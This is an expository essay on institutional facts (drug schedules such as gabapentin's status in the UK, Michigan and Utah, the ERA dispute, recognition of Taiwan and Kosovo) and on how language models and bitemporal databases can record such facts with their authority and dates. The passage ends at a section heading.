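# How AI systems should handle facts that exist only by institutional declaration

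## What an official declaration makes true

A declared fact is true because a body with the power to declare it has done so. Examples include a drug's place on a schedule of controlled substances and the official name of a government department. Philosophers usually call these "institutional facts". A natural fact, such as the boiling point of a liquid, is true whatever any institution says. The body that makes the declaration is the issuing authority, and its declaration counts only within a certain scope, i.e. for a territory, a group of people or a purpose. Many people now ask language models about both kinds of fact. Questions about declared facts are harder in one respect, because the right answer depends on whose declaration matters and on the date.

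Gabapentin, which doctors prescribe for epilepsy and nerve pain, became a controlled drug in the United Kingdom at 00.01 on 1 April 2019. According to the government circular *Control of pregabalin and gabapentin under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* (2019), an amending order took effect then and made it a Class C drug. The law restricts the supply and possession of controlled drugs more tightly than those of ordinary medicines.

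Gabapentin is not a controlled substance under US federal law. A fact sheet from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) lists it as not controlled, and the DEA's online list of regulatory actions (2026) shows nothing on the drug between July and 4 December 2026. But states may schedule drugs that federal law does not. They do so under their police powers, their general authority to legislate for health and safety, as a researcher explains in CPHLR's *Tracking State-Level Gabapentin Regulation* (2026), an interview from a public health law centre at Temple University. Michigan controlled gabapentin from January 2019 until May 2024. Utah has controlled it since 1 May 2024. Montana has controlled it since 1 October 2025, according to the Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *Gabapentin Fact Sheet* (2025).

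The same DEA sheet also contains a natural fact. At therapeutic doses, gabapentin does not bind to GABA-A or GABA-B receptors, the docking sites on nerve cells for the signalling chemical that gave the drug its name. This is true in every jurisdiction. If pharmacologists one day find it false, it will have been false all along, and everyone who wrote it down will have been mistaken. But anyone who wrote in 2020 that Michigan controlled gabapentin was right, and the statement became false only when the state changed its rules.

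### How a declaration works

The best-known account of how words can create facts is the philosopher John Searle's. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) offers a rough test, by which a fact is natural if it could have existed had there never been any conscious agents. The gravitational pull between the earth and the moon passes, but a twenty-dollar bill's status as money does not, because its paper and ink are money only among people who accept them as money. A fact that fails the test is still not a matter of opinion. Someone who thinks the bill is not money is wrong, just as someone who thinks gabapentin is uncontrolled in Utah is wrong.

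Searle uses a parable to show how a physical function can become an institutional one. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, high enough to keep people out. Over the years the wall decays into a line of stones that anyone could step across, but people still treat the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross. The stones still keep people out, but only because the community gives them a certain status. Searle calls this kind of function a status function, and his general formula for it is "X counts as Y in context C".

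In the British case, X is the compound gabapentin, Y is the status of a Class C drug, and C is UK law from 1 April 2019. Most of the trouble with declared facts comes from C. People leave it out in conversation because speaker and hearer usually live under the same authorities at the same time, but without it the sentence "gabapentin is a controlled drug" cannot be marked right or wrong. The formula can also be applied repeatedly, with the Y of one level serving as the X of the next. Certain words on paper count as an order, the order counts as an amendment to the Act, and giving a friend a few capsules then counts as supplying a controlled drug.

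The Y is put in place by a type of speech act called a declaration. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle sorts speech acts by how words and world are meant to fit each other. A statement is supposed to match the world as it already is, while with an order or a promise, the world is supposed to change to match the words. A declaration does both at once. The chair who says "the meeting is adjourned" ends the meeting by describing it as ended. J. L. Austin had already identified such sentences and named them performative utterances. The idea that these facts depend on background institutions goes back to Anscombe's *On Brute Facts* (1958), in which a grocer's delivery of potatoes leaves the customer owing money only where buying and selling exist.

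Legal drafting shows how a declaration makes something true. The summary of DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014), the federal rule that moved the painkiller tramadol into Schedule IV, begins "With the issuance of this final rule". The British order on gabapentin inserts the drug's name into a list, after furazabol. Searle also claims that every institutional fact needs language, which Colin McGinn disputes in The New York Review of Books, arguing that shared thought might be enough. Official acts are put in writing anyway, so the dispute hardly affects them.

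In Searle's last step, the new status gives people rights and duties, which he calls deontic powers. Hindriks, in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, explains that positive powers enable their holder to do something, while negative powers are requirements and obligations. For example, the US president may veto legislation and must give Congress a State of the Union message. In a later restatement, *Status Functions and Institutional Facts*, Searle treats the status and the powers as the same thing. On that view, knowing that gabapentin is a controlled drug is the same as knowing who may or must do what with it.

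The gabapentin cases support this reasonably well. Britain gives a controlled drug a class, which sets the criminal penalties, and a schedule, which mainly sets the rules for handling it as a medicine. When gabapentin was put in Class C and Schedule 3, possessing it without authority became an offence. Physiotherapists and podiatrists with prescribing rights could no longer prescribe it independently, as their regulator, the HCPC, had warned a few days earlier in *Reclassification of gabapentin and pregabalin* (2019). Since 1 May 2024, prescribers in Utah have needed both a state controlled-substance licence and a DEA registration to prescribe gabapentin. Without both, a new prescription is not valid and nobody may dispense it, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Gabapentin Update* (2024). A Utah nurse who relies on a chatbot's wrong answer can therefore write a prescription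 that has no legal effect.

### The common kinds

Drug schedules are one kind of declared fact. A schedule sorts things into grades, each with its own rules, as when the DEA put tramadol in Schedule IV. A designation singles out a person or group for treatment under a particular law. The US State Department, for example, designated Hezbollah a foreign terrorist organisation in 1997. When one state recognises another body, it accepts that body as a state or a government, as the United States did with Kosovo in 2008. Institutions also declare official names. The DEA published a final rule on 25 November 2026 that renames the "narcotic treatment program" in its regulations the "opioid treatment program". People hold offices by declaration too, as George W. Bush held the US presidency when Searle used him as an example in 2006.

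Official declarations differ in whom they bind. Utah's schedule binds everyone who handles gabapentin in Utah. The United States' recognition of Kosovo settled how American officials were to treat Kosovo, but Serbia remained free to refuse recognition, and it did. An answer to "Is Kosovo a state?" therefore needs to specify an authority, much as an answer to the gabapentin question does, even though it sounds like a question about geography.

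### What natural facts lack

A declared fact can change instantly without any physical change in the thing it describes. Gabapentin became a controlled drug in Britain at 00.01 on 1 April 2019, but the capsules stayed the same. Some declarations also expire on a set date. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), a temporary order of August 2026, put three compounds related to 7-hydroxymitragynine, an opioid-like substance found in the kratom plant, into Schedule I until 26 August 2028. Unless the agency extends the order or makes it permanent, the statement that these compounds are in Schedule I will become false soon after that day, even if no one takes further action.

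Declared facts also differ between authorities. Utah began to control gabapentin on 1 May 2024, and Michigan stopped on 28 May. Both changes are facts, but no physical condition explains why the states differ. By contrast, water boils at a lower temperature in Denver than in Miami because of air pressure, and the same pressure would give the same result in either city.

Finally, an authority can undo what it has declared. Michigan's removal of gabapentin is instructive because the text that did it never mentions gabapentin. The rules of the Michigan Board of Pharmacy (2024) adopt the federal schedules and add a list of substances that the state treats differently. Gabapentin appears in neither place, and so it is not controlled. A reader who searched the rules for the drug's name would find nothing, and would have to know how the two lists fit together to see that finding nothing is the answer.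 The trade association NACDS put the result into words for pharmacies: a prescriber without a controlled-substance licence could now prescribe gabapentin, and pharmacies no longer had to report it to the state's monitoring system. (NACDS gave the date as 31 May, three days later than the date in the rules.)

The reversal seems to have changed what doctors did. *Descheduling Gabapentin Linked to Increased Dispensing* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study by Katherine Gora Combs and colleagues, which found that Michigan pharmacies filled roughly 35 gabapentin prescriptions for every 1,000 people on Medicaid in the spring quarter of 2024, and roughly 40 in the quarter after the removal. Dispensing of pregabalin, a similar drug that stayed under federal control, did not change significantly. That comparison makes the removal a plausible cause of the increase, although the evidence comes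 from one state and a short period.

Undoing a declaration does not remove the documents that reported it. The Michigan Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs' press release, *Gabapentin Scheduled as Controlled Substance to help with State's Opioid Epidemic* (2019), was still online in 2026. Optum Perks' consumer page *Is gabapentin a controlled substance* describes the drug's legal status in other states as of April 2025, but still lists Michigan among the states that have taken steps to control it.

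### How a language model comes to state facts

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the passage, and repeats. Developers train the model on a very large collection of documents. They have it predict the next piece of text, then slightly adjust its internal numbers to make the piece that really came next more probable. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers to turn it into an assistant.

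This procedure makes the model likelier to produce words such as "controlled" and "Schedule V" after "gabapentin" and "Michigan", but it doesn't create a record with fields for the drug, the authority and the dates. The model can also learn patterns that involve dates and places, so a question that mentions Utah or 2018 will shift the probabilities. But the documents come from many years and countries, and mostly omit that context. Searle, for example, refers to George W. Bush as president of the United States in his 2006 article and to Barack Obama as president in the other paper. Both statements are in the present tense and were true when he made them. A human reader can check the publication date, but in training data the date may be far from the sentence or missing.

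A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training collection contains nothing. A model with a cutoff in March 2024 could have learned a good deal about gabapentin's control in Michigan but nothing about the removal taking effect. A somewhat later cutoff may not help much, because documents about a legal change accumulate over years and the newest rule starts with the fewest. CPHLR dates most state action on gabapentin to the years 2016 to 2019, so much of the commentary probably describes the law as it stood then.

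Retrieval is the usual way around the cutoff. When a question arrives, the system searches a set of documents and gives the model the relevant passages to answer from. The DEA launched a chatbot that works this way, Ask REGIS, in beta on 10 September 2026. It draws on approved DEA documents, and the DEA warns users that its responses may sometimes be "incomplete, inaccurate, or outdated". Retrieval can supply a rule made yesterday, but it can also supply Michigan's 2019 press release, and a system limited to federal documents may find nothing on state law.

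### Outdated, invented and wrong-authority answers

Suppose a pharmacist in Michigan asks a model in December 2026 whether gabapentin is a controlled substance in the state. The correct answer is no. If the model replies that gabapentin is in Schedule V, its answer is outdated, though it was once correct under the right authority. Years of Michigan documents that were accurate when written would be enough to produce this error.

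If the model replies "yes, Schedule 3", it has given a wrong-authority answer, meaning one that is correct under some authority (here the British one) but not under the one relevant to the question. This mistake is easy to make because the British and American lists use the word "schedule" for different sets of grades.

A reply of "yes, Schedule IV" about gabapentin would be an invented answer, because the drug has never been in that federal schedule. A model can also make this error by blending associations, even if no document contains it. Gabapentin and tramadol appear together in texts about pain and misuse, and tramadol is in the federal Schedule IV, so a model that has learned both associations may assign tramadol's schedule to gabapentin.

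The definitions overlap a little. "Schedule 3" was never correct in Michigan, so it also fits the definition of an invented answer, but "wrong-authority" is more useful because it identifies where the answer came from. The wording of a reply doesn't always show which error has occurred. A model that tells a Utah prescriber that gabapentin is not controlled may be repeating Utah's position from before May 2024 or federal law. Repeating federal law would give the Michigan pharmacist the right answer, but would have given the wrong one on 27 May 2024.

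## Who has the power to declare, and what reporting a declaration commits one to

A declaration works only if the right body makes it in the right way. J. L. Austin gave the example of a man who smashes a bottle against a ship and names it the *Mr. Stalin*. The ship does not get the name, because nobody chose him to name it. Austin called such failures misfires and distinguished them from abuses, such as a promise made with no intention of keeping it, which is still a promise. Similarly, an agency that schedules a drug for bad reasons has still scheduled it, at least until a court intervenes.

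### How official acts misfire

Sometimes the speaker lacks the power to make the declaration. Gabapentin is on Utah's list of controlled substances but not the federal one, and neither the DEA nor Utah's legislature can change the other's list. In other cases the institution has the power but skips a required step. Before the DEA permanently schedules a drug, federal law normally requires it to publish a proposal and let the public comment and ask for a hearing. A press release announcing that a drug "will be Schedule I" therefore doesn't change the drug's status.

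A court can also void an act that officials had meant to enforce. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop treating as citizens many children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the order, according to MultiState, a government relations firm, and upheld the constitutional guarantee that nearly everyone born on US soil is a citizen. On the Court's reading of the Constitution, these children had been citizens since birth, so the ruling confirmed their citizenship rather than granting it.

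Other rulings are less retroactive. American courts sometimes find a regulation defective but leave it in force while the agency repairs it. Readers can't tell from a headline that a court "ruled against" a regulation whether it had legal force last year, or even whether it has legal force today.

### The Equal Rights Amendment

On 17 January 2025, three days before leaving office, President Joe Biden announced that the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) was the twenty-eighth amendment to the US Constitution. The ERA would bar the federal government and the states from denying equal rights on account of sex. Congress proposed it in 1972, and it needed ratification by 38 states. *Lawsuits argue Equal Rights Amendment is valid constitutional amendment* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that 35 states ratified it within the seven years Congress had allowed. Congress extended the deadline to 1982, but no more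 states ratified in that time. Nevada, Illinois and Virginia ratified between 2017 and 2020, bringing the total to 38 if the late votes count and five states' attempts to withdraw their ratifications do not.

The key words in Biden's *Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment* (2025), "I affirm what I believe", fit an assertion better than a declaration. Biden dated the 38th ratification to Virginia's vote of 27 January 2020. If he was right, the amendment had already been part of the Constitution for almost five years, and his statement did not change its status. If he was wrong, his statement could not make the amendment valid, because presidents have no role in amending the Constitution, as PBS News' *Biden declares Equal Rights Amendment 'law of the land'* (2025) pointed out. He also did not tell the Archivist of the United States to certify the amendment.

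The Archivist heads the National Archives and by law publishes a new amendment, with a certificate, after receiving notice that enough states have ratified it. A month before Biden spoke, the Archivist, Colleen Shogan, and her deputy had said in the National Archives' *Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment Ratification Process* (2024) that they could not legally publish the ERA. They relied on court decisions and two Justice Department opinions, which they read as upholding the deadline. After Biden's announcement, the Archives told reporters that "the underlying legal and procedural issues" had not changed, according to The Washington Times (2025).

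Supporters of the amendment think Shogan overstepped. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, in *Gillibrand Statement In Response To National Archivist's Refusal* (2024), called the Archivist's role "purely ministerial" and disputed Shogan's reading of the second Justice Department opinion. Gillibrand has a point about the role. Article V of the Constitution makes an amendment valid "when ratified" by three-fourths of the states, which suggests that the states' votes create the new law and the certificate only records it. But even a clerk with no discretion has to know whether 38 valid ratifications have arrived, and that depends on the deadline.

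The deadline's validity is disputed. Marshall (2026), in *EQUAL MEANS EQUAL Appeals Federal Court Ruling in Landmark Constitutional Equality Case*, argues against it on behalf of a group suing to have the ERA enforced. Congress put the deadline in the clause proposing the amendment, not in the text that the states ratified. The group argues that Article V gives Congress no power to set a binding deadline. Supporters also point to the Twenty-seventh Amendment, which became part of the Constitution in 1992, 203 years after Congress proposed it. The government cites Supreme Court decisions from 1921 and 1939 that allow Congress to set a reasonable time limit. The 1921 decision concerned a deadline written into the amendment itself, so supporters have some room to argue that it doesn't apply to the ERA.

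Backers of the Equal Rights Amendment have so far lost in court. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to order certification because Illinois and Nevada had not shown a "clear and indisputable right" to it, as reported in the ABA Journal's *Backers of Equal Rights Amendment lose mandamus bid in DC Circuit*. Because that test is so demanding, failing it doesn't prove the amendment invalid. The Ninth Circuit went further in *Valame v. Trump* (2025), a case brought by a man who objected to male-only draft registration. The judges rejected his claim because too few states had ratified the amendment by 30 June 1982 and because the Archivist had not published or certified it. They did not say whether the second reason would have been enough alone.

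The history of that opinion also shows how much procedure can matter. The Ninth Circuit first decided the case in July 2025 in an unpublished memorandum, which does not bind later panels of the court. On 4 November, the judges granted a request for publication, withdrew the memorandum and issued a published opinion, which does bind later panels. On 21 April 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts also rejected the argument about the deadline, and the plaintiffs filed their opening brief on appeal in August.

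A good answer to "Is the ERA part of the Constitution?" is therefore that it is not, according to the courts that have ruled and the official who publishes amendments, although supporters are still litigating. It would be a mistake to reply that the amendment is valid according to the president and invalid according to the Archivist, because that presents them as competing authorities when neither has the power to amend the Constitution.

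### Is X a state?

Both sides of the ERA dispute accept Article V but disagree about what it requires. Disputes over statehood under international law can be more fundamental, because no higher body has a general power to decide which entities are states. International lawyers have two main theories of what recognizing a state does.

On the constitutive theory, other states make an entity a state by recognising it. On the declaratory theory, an entity is a state once it meets certain conditions, and recognition merely acknowledges this. (Confusingly, the constitutive theory is the one that treats recognition as a declaration in Searle's sense.) The usual conditions come from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American states, which lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The convention adds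 that a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by other states.

Constitutive theorists hold that Kosovo is a state for the United States, which recognizes it, but not for Serbia, which doesn't. Declaratory theorists judge statehood by population, territory and government, so their answer is the same for everyone, and either the United States or Serbia is mistaken.

The constitutive theory has trouble explaining how many recognitions are enough, or who recognised the first states. It also seems to imply that an unrecognised state has no rights against an invader. Most international lawyers now prefer the declaratory theory, but it doesn't fully match practice, because governments go on treating a country as a state after its government has lost control of much of the territory. The fourth Montevideo condition also makes statehood depend partly on recognition again, because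 it is hard to conduct foreign relations with governments that refuse to deal with you.

Taiwan has its own population, territory and government, and formal relations with a few states, so it seems to qualify as a state under the declaratory theory. But James Crawford, a leading authority on the creation of states, concluded that it was not a state, largely because its government had never clearly claimed to be separate from China. Under the constitutive theory, Taiwan is a state for Paraguay but not for China.

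Beverley and Limbaugh (2025), in *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty*, propose a way to store such disputes in a database. If the database contains both "Taiwan is sovereign" and "Taiwan is not sovereign", it contradicts itself. They therefore start from the claims, which nobody disputes: everyone agrees that Taiwan claims sovereignty and that China denies it. Two rules connect the claims to the status. Under the rule SOV, a state S can hold the role of sovereign only if some state S₁ recognises S as sovereign. Under REC, S₁ recognises S only if S₁ has publicly documented and declared the recognition. In symbols:

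Sovereign(S) → there is an S₁ such that Recognises(S₁, S)

Recognises(S₁, S) → Declares(S₁, S)

Under the rules, recognition is necessary for sovereignty but not sufficient. In the Taiwan example, the user first enters two claims, Taiwan's that it is sovereign and China's that it is not. The user then derives two relations from these claims, that Taiwan recognises Taiwan's sovereignty and that China denies it. All four entries are consistent with one another. The user may then add that Taiwan is sovereign, or leave the matter open. If the user adds it, the rules link the entry to the recognition and the public claim behind it, so anyone who checks will see that the only recognition in this small example is Taiwan's own. Recognition by Paraguay would add some weight, and recognition by the United Nations would add much more.

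Keeping the claims separate from the verdict is the most useful part of the proposal. The rules are weaker. Because S₁ can be S itself, SOV excludes hardly anyone who wants to be sovereign, and Beverley and Limbaugh offer no scale for the weight that is supposed to separate strong cases from weak ones. A declaratory theorist would reject SOV but could still use the record of claims. REC is too strict, since the Montevideo Convention allows tacit recognition through acts that imply it. Beverley and Limbaugh also advise recording when each claim was made, but neither rule contains a date. Honduras recognised the government in Taipei until March 2023 and then switched to Beijing, so the relation should read Recognises(S₁, S, t), where t is the time at which it holds.

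### Facts that nobody has in mind

A record of claims works well when somebody has made a claim, but many declared facts hold even though nobody has ever thought about the particular case. This seems to conflict with Searle's view that such facts depend on people collectively accepting them. The philosopher Barry Smith supports this objection with two examples. If a forger floods Albania with fake dollars and everyone there accepts them, they are still forgeries. A man may fool a whole community, including its officials, into thinking he owns a house, while the real owner has no idea that it is hers.

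Almäng's *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* defends a modified version of Searle's view. Laws usually give a status S in context C to anything that meets a condition K, rather than naming individual things, and people need only accept that general rule. Someone who meets the law's condition for owning a house owns it even if nobody, herself included, believes she does. US drug law, for example, places fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I by describing their chemical structure, so a chemist who makes a new compound that fits the description has made a Schedule I drug before any official has heard of it.

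Almäng argues that whether a thing works in the way its status entitles it to does depend on how people see the particular case. A forged note buys groceries as long as the shopkeeper believes it is genuine. Likewise, a Michigan pharmacist who missed the change of May 2024 and went on refusing gabapentin prescriptions from unlicensed prescribers was still treating the drug as controlled after that status had ended. What people do in practice is therefore sometimes poor evidence of the law.

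Almäng concedes that the defence has a limit. General Pinochet became president of Chile in 1974 because people widely accepted him as president, and no legal condition made him so. After a coup, acceptance of the particular person may be the only basis for their status as president.

If a status rests on acceptance, people who reject it pose a different problem. Searle answers that acceptance does not require approval, and that people often go along with institutions they would like to abolish. That covers someone who pays a tax while campaigning against it. Flynn (2012), in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, thinks this answer misses people who reject the belief on which an institution rests. Early Christians in Rome accepted much of the government's authority but refused to take part in civic acts that implied belief in the Roman gods. They disagreed with a claim about the world, whereas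 someone who dislikes the rules of baseball does not. Flynn's distinction improves on Searle's answer, but it doesn't undermine the record, because a Roman official held his powers under Roman law whether or not Christians believed in Jupiter.

Another criticism is that a declaration changes nothing in the object itself, even if the points about rules and dissenters are right. On this view, a new legal status is what the philosopher Peter Geach called a "mere Cambridge change". When a boy outgrows his father, the father becomes the shorter of the two without shrinking. Similarly, gabapentin capsules became "controlled in Utah" without any change in the capsules. Physics gives this view some support. A declaration is supposed to take effect at once, however far away the object is, but according to special relativity no cause can act faster than light, and observers in relative motion can disagree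 about which distant events are simultaneous. This isn't a problem if a declaration changes only which descriptions of the object are true.

Searle may not need to resist this criticism, since he already calls such facts observer-relative. But it does explain why nobody can discover a drug's legal status by analysing the drug. It also makes retroactive declarations less mysterious, because a university that awards a degree in June with effect from March doesn't have to change the graduate in the past.

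### Reporting a rule without endorsing it

Searle wrote that there is "no neutral way to describe" an institution like the papacy, because believers trace its powers to God while he traces them to collective acceptance. Flynn replies that an observer can describe what believers hold, and its role in the institution, without judging whether it is true. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had already given a general account of this way of talking.

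Raz imagines telling a vegetarian friend at a dinner party, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz eats meat and sees no reason to avoid the dish. He calls his remark a detached statement because he speaks from his friend's point of view without sharing it. Lawyers often do the same, as when a solicitor tells a client "you must file by Friday" without saying that the deadline is fair or that anyone has a moral duty to meet it.

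The truth of a detached statement depends on what the rules require, as the ownership of Smith's house does, so the statement isn't a report of what people believe, either. In another of Raz's examples, a Catholic who is an expert in rabbinical law advises an Orthodox Jewish friend who knows less about it. The advice can be correct even if the friend has never heard of the rule in question.

The speaker is therefore committed to the claim that the rule exists, has this content and applies to this case, but not to the claim that the rule is wise or that whoever made it is legitimate. Someone who thinks the US list of foreign terrorist organisations is propaganda can still say truthfully that Hezbollah is on it. The bare sentence "Hezbollah is a terrorist organisation" is riskier, because a listener may take it as the speaker's own judgement. The shared context at Raz's dinner party makes the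 point of view obvious, but a chatbot's user often has no such context, which is a good reason for the model to name the authority.

Naming the authority can mislead too. "According to the British government, gabapentin is a controlled drug" sounds as if the speaker doubts it. "Gabapentin is a controlled drug under UK law" cites the same authority without suggesting doubt, and is usually better when nobody disputes the authority's power to make the declaration.

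Institutional facts can vary by place and date without making truth relative. "Gabapentin is controlled" is incomplete in the way that "it is three o'clock" is, and once someone adds the place and the date, it is true or false for everyone. Likewise, people in Beijing and Taipei can both accept the statement "China denies Taiwan's sovereignty".

The objection is right that a writer can avoid judging anything by attaching "according to" to any sentence. It would be wrong to call the ERA "law according to Biden", because no rule gives his view legal effect. A declaratory theorist will say that even a complete list of recognitions doesn't establish whether Taiwan is a state. A fair answer on Taiwan can give the recognitions as fact and say that lawyers disagree about whether they settle statehood.

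### Approved or safe, famine or hunger

Detachment is also limited because many official acts are supposed to track a condition in the world, and reporting the act does not report the condition. Flynn discusses Searle's example of a baseball umpire calling a strike. The umpire is supposed to call strikes only on pitches that meet the definition, so the call is an assertion that can be mistaken. It is also a declaration, because the pitch then counts as a strike in the game even if a replay shows that the umpire was wrong.

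Drug approval works in much the same way. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use and makes the medicine legal to market. The agency approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2004 the manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Throughout those five years, it was true that the FDA had approved Vioxx, even though the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. The approval gave people a decent reason to believe that Vioxx did not raise that risk, but reporting the approval was not the same as claiming this.

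With famine, people can be starving where no declaration has been made. Under the usual international standard, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, an area is in famine only if at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition and disease together. Analysts need data to apply these thresholds, and in a war they may be unable to collect them. A model that answers "no famine has been declared there" may be accurate about the classification and still badly mislead a user about the hunger.

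Questions about safety or hunger therefore require evidence about the actual conditions, and official status is one part of that evidence. Whether a pharmacy may sell a drug depends on the drug's official status, regardless of its chemistry.

### Can text prediction capture institutional roles?

A language model handling declarations has to track who spoke, with what power and under which rules. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, argue that training on text cannot produce this ability. Their example is the sentence "I sentence you to ten years", which gets its force from being spoken by a judge and from courts, precedent and enforcement. Developers train a model to predict the text of a court ruling in the same way as a forum post about sentencing. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that the model learns the wording of institutional speech but not what makes it binding.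 They add that such speech is scarce in training data. Parliamentary proceedings, for example, made up less than one per cent by weight of the Pile, a well-known training collection. They use "democratic ontology deficit" to mean the resulting mismatch between the categories that models learn and those that democratic life needs, which are role, responsibility, relationship and purpose.

They tested three small models, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, by looking at internal activity, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They gave each model 100 everyday scenes in pairs of prompts that differed by one word, such as telling it to pretend to be a "communal" or an "independent" person. The differences in activity gave them a direction inside the model from independent to communal. They then gave each model 35 new scenes without either label and measured where its activity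 fell along that direction, from 0 (independent) to 1 (communal).

Llama 2 scored −0.047 on this measure of role, slightly beyond the independent end. Llama 3 scored −0.039 and Mistral 0.008. On a similar scale for honesty, Llama 2 scored 0.707 and Llama 3 did better, at 0.905. On relationship, a scale that sets "accountable" against "independent", the two Llama models scored about 0.8 and Mistral 0.326.

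We can infer little about institutional roles from these results. Ceresa and Ceresa deliberately left institutional vocabulary out of the scenes, which involve things like a neighbour's broken fence or a friend who cancels plans. A model that leans towards "independent" when a fence blows down might still correctly distinguish a judge, who can pass sentence, from a forum user, who cannot. The comparison with honesty is also shaky, because dishonesty is a fault in an assistant, whereas independence and communal feeling are both respectable ways to approach a neighbour. Ceresa and Ceresa also note that they measured internal structure, not behaviour, and that larger models may differ.

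The theoretical argument is too strong, because text contains evidence of authority that a model can use for prediction. A court opinion carries a date and the names of the court and judges. Later opinions cite it, lawyers argue about its scope, and newspapers report that someone went to prison. Forum posts rarely get such responses, so a model that can tell the two apart will better predict the text that follows. It can in principle learn the difference, but nothing guarantees that it will do so for an obscure state pharmacy rule.

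The worry is more plausible in narrower cases. When a document has lost its heading and date, or thousands of pages repeat a claim without attribution, the model has only weak evidence of the source and may rely on how often the claim appears instead. An experimenter could test this by giving a model a court order and a more fluent forum post that contradicts it, then removing the order's heading to see whether the answer changes.

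## Recording a fact with its authority and dates

A court order without its heading and date is hard to use because neither people nor language models can tell who issued it or whether it still holds. A database can prevent this problem by storing a few extra fields with each declared fact. Michigan's control of gabapentin shows which fields it needs.

The record begins with a specific claim, such as "Gabapentin is in Schedule V". "Gabapentin is restricted" is too vague to be true or false under any authority. The record also needs a field for the issuing authority. Without it, the claim would seem to contradict Britain's entry, which lists the drug in Schedule 3, and a program that looks for contradictions might delete one of two correct entries. Another field gives the scope, which is often just the authority's territory. But some court rulings bind only the parties to the case, and a database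 that omits the scope will apply them to everybody.

Valid time is the period during which the claim holds under the authority's rules. Without it, Michigan's 2019 scheduling would appear to be still in force. Databases often include the first day of the period and exclude the end date, so 28 May 2024, when the control ended, belongs only to the next period.

Record time is the date on which a register or database began to show the fact. Suppose a pharmacy chain added Michigan's change to its database on 3 June 2024. A pharmacist who checked it on 31 May would have wrongly refused a prescription from a doctor without a controlled-substance licence. An auditor who checked the database in July would find no reason for the refusal unless it also stored the record time.

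Applicability is the range of events that a rule governs, and Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured what can happen when a program ignores it. On 1 January 2015 South Korea changed its definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, replacing tests of staff and capital with tests of revenue. A transitional clause let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep the status until 31 March 2018. For some firms, the new ceilings alone therefore give the wrong status in 2016. Bae compared a program's verdicts with the status that listed firms had disclosed in their annual reports. Adding the clause raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. (Firms can also misreport their status, so the remaining disagreement isn't all the program's fault.)

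The last field is the source document. It doesn't affect whether the claim is true, but it lets a reader settle disagreements such as the one over the date of Michigan's change. The full entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Gabapentin is in Schedule V |
| Issuing authority | Michigan Board of Pharmacy |
| Scope | Everyone who handles the drug in Michigan |
| Valid time | January 2019 up to, but not including, 28 May 2024 |
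| Record time | From 3 June 2024, in the imaginary pharmacy database |
| Applicability | Prescribing and dispensing during the valid time |
| Source document | The board's rules of 2019 and 2024 |

With these fields, the truth of a declared fact becomes a function of a claim p, an authority a, a date of validity v and a date of knowledge k:

T(p, a, v, k) is true if the database, as it stood on date k, held an entry for proposition p under authority a whose valid time includes date v, and false otherwise.

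In the pharmacy example, T(Schedule V, Michigan, 30 May 2024, 31 May 2024) is true, but it becomes false when k changes to 4 June 2024. The earlier value is legally wrong because the database was updated late, so the function is only as accurate as the register it uses. To answer a question about a past act, such as a sale or an offence, the program also needs the date of the act, which it checks against the applicability field.

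Returning "false otherwise" is also correct only if the register is complete. That is a reasonable assumption for Michigan's schedules, but a volunteer's list of which states recognise Kosovo may have gaps, so the function should return "unknown" for any state missing from it.

### Bitemporal databases

Database researchers have separated v from k since the 1980s. In *Semantics of Time-Varying Information*, Jensen and Snodgrass (1996) define valid time as the time when a fact is true in the reality the database models. Transaction time, their name for record time, is the time when the fact is current in the database. A bitemporal database keeps both. Valid time can lie in the past or the future, and users may revise it as they learn more. Transaction time can't run past the present, because nobody knows what the database will hold tomorrow, and users can't revise it, because that would falsify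 the database's own history.

The programmer Martin Fowler prefers the term "record time". His *Temporal Patterns* (2005) gives the example of an employee who earns $100 a day from 1 January. The company runs its payroll on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that the rate rose to $211 on 15 February, and on 4 April it learns that the new rate was actually $255. Its records showed a 25 February rate of $100 until 15 March, and $211 from then until 4 April. The company has to keep the old figures because it used the first one to pay the employee, and the tax authorities may ask why.

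In that example, the company's knowledge changed but the true rate for 25 February did not. A database of declared facts has to distinguish this from a change in the fact itself, because otherwise nobody could tell from it later whether an old answer had gone out of date or had never been true. *TGMS* (2026) describes a bitemporal database for AI agents that has a separate operation for each. "Retract" ends the valid time of an entry because the world has changed, and the entry remains correct for its own period. "Correct" ends the record time of an entry that was wrong and keeps the mistake on file. Michigan's removal of gabapentin calls for "retract", while a clerk's mistaken entry of "Schedule IV" would need "correct".

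Record time also makes an audit possible. A retrieval engine described in *post-graph-rag* (2026) stores it as "belief time", so an operator can reconstruct what the system would have told a user in March, before someone loaded a correction.

A single date is enough if the register always changes on the same day as the fact. According to de Martim's *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), many legal databases store only one date per provision and use it for both registration and legal effect. This works for most provisions but fails for laws with delayed or retroactive effect and for corrections to the official text. Because these cases are a minority, an ordinary test of the database may not reveal the problem.

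### In force and applicable

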